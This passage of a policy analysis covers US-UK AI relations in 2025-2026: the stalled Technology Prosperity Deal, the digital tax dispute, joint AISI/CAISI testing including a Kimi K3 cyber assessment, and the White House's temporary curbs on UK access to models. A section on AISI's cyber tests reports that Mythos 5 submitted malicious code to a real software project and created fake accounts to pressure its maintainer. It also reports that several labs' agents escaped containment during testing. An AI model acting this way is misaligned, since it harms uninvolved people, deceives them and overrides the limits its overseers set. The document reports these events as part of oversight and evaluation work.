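Some of this probably falls outside the start condition. When the two governments announced the trade deal in May, the US trade representative's office complained in its *Fact Sheet* that Britain had been unwilling to "fully address" the tax, so repealing it can hardly have been one of the "commitments" Kratsios wanted Britain to implement. The American case on online safety is a little stronger, because the fact sheet listed digital trade among the subjects still to settle, and the memorandum requires progress on formalising the trade deal as well as implementing it.

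The two governments had agreed a framework for pharmaceutical trade earlier in December, though their talks on steel had stalled. Because nobody had defined "substantive" progress, Washington could decide that the framework was not enough.

Reactions in Britain depended on what people thought of the underlying demands. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants Britain to repeal the tax, regretted the suspension but thought Britain should do more about barriers to digital trade. Tim Bierley of the campaign group Global Justice Now said concessions would only lead to further demands. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, saw a weakness in Britain's whole post-Brexit strategy of attracting American investment while keeping its freedom to regulate.

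### Renewed talks and the tariff threat

Talks resumed in February 2026, but AI was not central to them. They began with civil nuclear cooperation and fusion, according to *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume* (Miller, 2026). These were probably easier to start with, since the nuclear chapter had definite targets and no connection with online platforms. Asked about the negotiations in Parliament, junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was in daily contact with the key figures in the United States (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026).

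The tax dispute then got worse. In April Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" if it kept the tax (Lacey, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, 2026). In June he extended the threat to every country with such a tax and set the rate at 100 per cent (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026).

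Meanwhile, British ministers were looking for other partners. In June, Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested that Britain and the European Union explore a technology partnership modelled on the American one (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). In September, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that Britain's alignment with the European Union was making it harder to expand the 2025 trade deal (Euronews, *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'*, 2026).

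Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, suggested before taking office that he would enforce regulation more firmly and abandon his predecessor's "tech boosterism". But days before he became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

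In August, after the administration warned that the 100 per cent tariff was "not a bluff", Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) called this a concession, but it was a small one. Kirkwood cites a Politico report that the government meant to replace the tax with "a global solution" once one was in place, and until then companies would go on paying. Starmer's government had come closer to giving way, almost cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs.

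On the other side, a group of civil society organisations wrote to Burnham and his chancellor on 21 September, asking them to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). If ministers agreed, a dispute that has so far had little to do with AI would directly affect frontier developers.

### Separate agreements on fusion and defence

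The two governments have continued to make narrower agreements while the memorandum is stalled. On 14 September 2026, the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero announced that they would sign agreements at the Global Fusion Summit (*UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy*, 2026). These would combine their expertise in AI, computing and fusion, and provide for cooperation on regulating fusion energy. Both subjects are in the memorandum's nuclear chapter, so part of its programme is going ahead through separate agreements.

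A partnership on military AI followed about a week later. It joins the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), the two offices will work on protecting critical national infrastructure and on trusted systems that both countries' forces can use together, in areas including sea lanes and airspace. Nothing in the memorandum's AI chapter is as openly military as this partnership.

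The defence partnership coincided with Burnham's first speech to the United Nations. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also promised to press for global AI rules through the G20 group of large economies, an idea that Trump rejects. Britain could evidently work with Washington on military AI while disagreeing with it about global governance. Neither September agreement seems to have required the tax dispute to end first.

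### Whether the memorandum ever took effect

The Technology Prosperity Deal has probably never taken effect. Neither government appears to have announced a start date, and since December 2025 the United States has maintained that Britain has not met the condition for one. There is also no public sign of the two meetings due after the start, a ministerial working group within six months and a formal review within twelve. Had the memorandum started on the day it was signed, those deadlines would have fallen in March and September 2026.

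Some official language, however, suggests that implementation had begun. Kratsios wrote of "resuming" work and of "productive collaboration" under the deal, and British officials described a pause in implementation. On the day of the signing, the American telecommunications agency also announced a second memorandum, on implementing the first (NTIA (2025)). Officials most likely started preparatory work in the autumn without waiting for the condition to be met, which they were free to do because the text was not binding.

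In late October 2026, Kirkwood described the revival as partial and the deal's future as uncertain, with the negotiations on the tax and online safety still stalled. CAISI and AISI did not need the memorandum to work together, because their 2024 agreement had taken effect immediately and without any trade conditions.

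## What analysts expected for frontier AI governance, and what happened in 2026

Early commentary on the Technology Prosperity Deal dealt mostly with investment, China and Britain's dependence on American companies. That dependence became a practical problem for AISI in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show AISI their new models until American officials had tested them.

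### Readings of the deal

*With a New ‘Tech Special Relationship’* (2025), by Keegan McBride, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Tony Blair Institute, argued that both countries would gain. The American think tank CNAS posted an extract the day before the signing. McBride put Britain's share of the world's AI computing power at 3 per cent and America's at 75 per cent. Britain would contribute researchers, universities and start-ups, and the United States infrastructure, energy and money. He added that Britain would need bold reforms at home, or others would write the rules. His argument assumes that American technology stays available to British users.

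Hogan Lovells thought the deal was partly meant to help the two countries outpace China. The firm expected Britain's reputation for sound regulation to make American leadership more credible abroad, and expected Britain to gain more influence over international standards in return. But it was unsure who would control the infrastructure and the models, and asked whether someone would hold a "kill switch".

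The harshest of these assessments, Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale*, starts from the position of middle powers. The United States and China hold over 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so no other country can expect to beat them. Some middle powers, like Taiwan and the Netherlands, specialise in one part of the supply chain. The European Union pools its resources, and the United Arab Emirates has sided with Washington. Britain also sided with Washington, although it had strong research, talent and data and nobody had forced it to choose. The article calls this an "unnecessary and premature capitulation". It concedes that the deal could strengthen Britain, mainly by securing continued access to the American frontier laboratories.

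In October 2026, with the trade talks still stalled, Kirkwood was more worried about British law. She asked whether ministers would give up powers over digital companies to get closer to Washington. She cited a February 2025 memorandum in which the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American firms. The same reasoning could apply to frontier AI, since a British law requiring tests of the most capable models would affect almost only American companies.

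### Joint tests since 2024

The two institutes were testing models together before the deal. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists a joint pre-deployment test from when both were still called safety institutes. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release.

Both institutes continued this work after their 2025 renamings. CyberScoop reported that they had studied ChatGPT's capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and that OpenAI had extended the arrangement to its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Microsoft has also made agreements with both institutes, which it described in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Separate agreements make it easier for the institutes to compare results, but they do not guarantee a joint test.

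UK AISI and CAISI ran another joint test in July 2026, on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own machines, by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

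In one part of the assessment, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. In the other part, it worked on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the one complete attack suggests a risk mainly to small organisations with weak security.

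This assessment is good evidence for Hogan Lovells' view because it measured how far a Chinese model lagged behind American ones. But the governments did not need the Technology Prosperity Deal to carry it out. The memorandum had been suspended for seven months, and the institutes had planned a joint test of a publicly accessible model in their 2024 agreement.

Both countries also stayed in the international network of institutes, which has ten members and has likewise dropped "Safety" from its name. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice.

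### American control over model releases

While the institutes were working together, the White House was taking control of who could use the most capable American models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which did not return until 1 July.

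*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the controls effectively banned foreigners from using either model. Opposition came quickly, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026).

The administration kept some control after the ban ended. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which organisations could use their models for cybersecurity work, Anthropic through a group called Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar one called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July both companies needed government approval for their lists. The White House described participation as voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed. Companies wanted to join the government's "trusted partner" programme, though The Information's *Confusion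 Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about it.

This largely answers Hogan Lovells' question about a kill switch. The American government could cut off foreign users of a commercial model, including those in allied countries, and did so within nine months of signing the deal. McBride had expected that Britain could "plug into" American infrastructure, but that now depended on US government decisions in which Britain had no formal role.

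### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model has relaxed safeguards so that approved organisations can use it to find software flaws, and Anthropic released it only to American organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, although similar American bodies had received it. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it was the first Anthropic model to bypass the institute.

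Early reports treated this as the company's decision, and Kelly wrote of fears that American developers were becoming "protectionist". But Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

On 22 September the two companies launched more models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

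An unnamed senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official also explained that the developers were American and that Washington had been treating each new frontier release this way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each additional organisation that holds the model increases the risk of a leak. The claim about long-standing policy is weaker. If the White House had applied the policy to every new model, AISI would probably have been unable to test earlier Anthropic models before release too, unless American testers had always finished early enough to give it time. The official may have been describing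 a practice that began with the June order.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. It could presumably still use Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol after their launch, as any customer could. But developers can fix problems more easily before release, and testers often need a version that customers cannot get. In the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, the two institutes ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, because testers cannot easily measure how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to help. Mythos 5.1 had no public version, so AISI could not test it even as a customer.

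On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could now share models with AISI but did not have to. A Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, and no official explanation is public.

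Commentators usually say the restriction lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so it lacked access for nearly six weeks at least. By December, AISI was testing new OpenAI systems again.

### Why AISI had no legal remedy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that it relies on goodwill and that only legislation could change that. Ministers promised a law on frontier models in January 2025 but never introduced one. The government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. AISI notes that all three include commitments to work with it, but AISI cannot enforce them.

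Britain also had no claim against the American government. The Technology Prosperity Deal's clause on the institutes does not mention access to models, and the deal was suspended anyway. The 2024 agreement provides for sharing information, but neither government can use it to demand a company's unreleased product.

A British law making AISI testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain might have helped with some of the models. The White House had only made a request, so companies could have cited their British legal duty as a reason to decline it. But the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling in Britain. If Washington had used export controls again, as it did in June, the companies would almost certainly have obeyed American law first.

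Just Security's warning about dependence therefore looks sound, but the deal did not cause the dependence. AISI has needed the consent of American companies since its creation in 2023. AISI's loss of early access to the frontier laboratories' models is more damaging to the case for the deal, because Britain had aligned itself with Washington partly to keep its access to those laboratories, a benefit that even Just Security acknowledged.

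### The incident in AISI's own cyber tests

AISI had suffered an embarrassing failure shortly before the dispute. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. It announced the incident on 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), which reports that OpenAI models were also involved.

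The AI Security Institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 during the pause, and the reported reversal came ten days after AISI said it was ready to resume. A cautious official could reasonably have hesitated to give a stronger hacking model to a laboratory that had just lost control of the previous one.

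No public statement connects the incident to the request, though, and most of the evidence suggests that it was not the reason. The American official mentioned the companies' nationality and the security of American systems, but not British testing. The request covered all new models, not only those with unusual hacking abilities. AISI's failure was also not unique. CNAS notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. The incident may still have made the request easier to justify in private.

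### The October reporting rule and CAISI's new name

In late September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies after meeting their leaders, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. His administration had begun by revoking a different reporting requirement, introduced under Biden. Reuters wrote that Trump's resistance to binding safety requirements appeared to be weakening. Reuters described no penalty for failing to report, so it is hard to judge how binding the new rule is.

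Trump also ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA officials rushed to change the agency's documents and computer systems. Because of the order, AISI, writing on 12 October, called its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

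CAISI is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its duties, as NIST describes them, are essentially the same as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST keeps a single list of the centre's work under all three of its names.

The centre's recent work includes guidance on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. It has also drafted advice on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do a task they could not otherwise manage, and is taking comments until February 2027. Despite its name, the centre has not begun speculating about machines far beyond human ability.

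### Britain's wider cooperation on AI

Burnham had promised in his UN speech on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with "appropriate transparency". The AI Security Institute (AISI) took up part of that work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI warned that some risks now appear while companies are still developing a model, which makes testing just before release less useful. It said it wanted to help the industry agree on good practice that might later become formal standards, and was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

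On 13 October, two days after news of the American reversal, Britain renewed its AI partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans to develop common security standards, regularly exchange information about frontier capabilities and share sensitive information through Five Eyes channels. The two countries will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. These plans go further than the Technology Prosperity Deal's clause on the institutes, but Canada cannot replace the United States because the companies that build the leading models are mostly American.

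Governments also mix the terms "safety" and "security". Britain calls its agreement with Canada a partnership on AI security, while Canada's institute still has "Safety" in its name. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations the day before Burnham spoke. Burnham planned to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

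That plan could bring Britain into conflict with Washington, which rejects global governance of AI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the restored access a big win for Britain but predicted a fight over its call for international regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted AISI to become less dependent on early access. They suggested that it help British companies become trusted testers of AI and do more research on how to verify what AI developers and agents have done. AISI could build on Inspect, its free testing software, which evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use.

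The US and UK governments still agree about much of the technical work. Both test for cyber and biological risks, rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and now worry about incidents during testing. They disagree about international rules, and the September request showed that they also disagree about whether an ally should have to wait while American officials test a model first.

Kirkwood's warning about trade is harder to assess. No public evidence suggests that Washington tied AISI's access to the digital tax or online safety rules. But when Reynolds argued against a frontier AI law in December, one of his reasons was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. If ministers already fear losing those models, Washington may not need a trade agreement to discourage British regulation.
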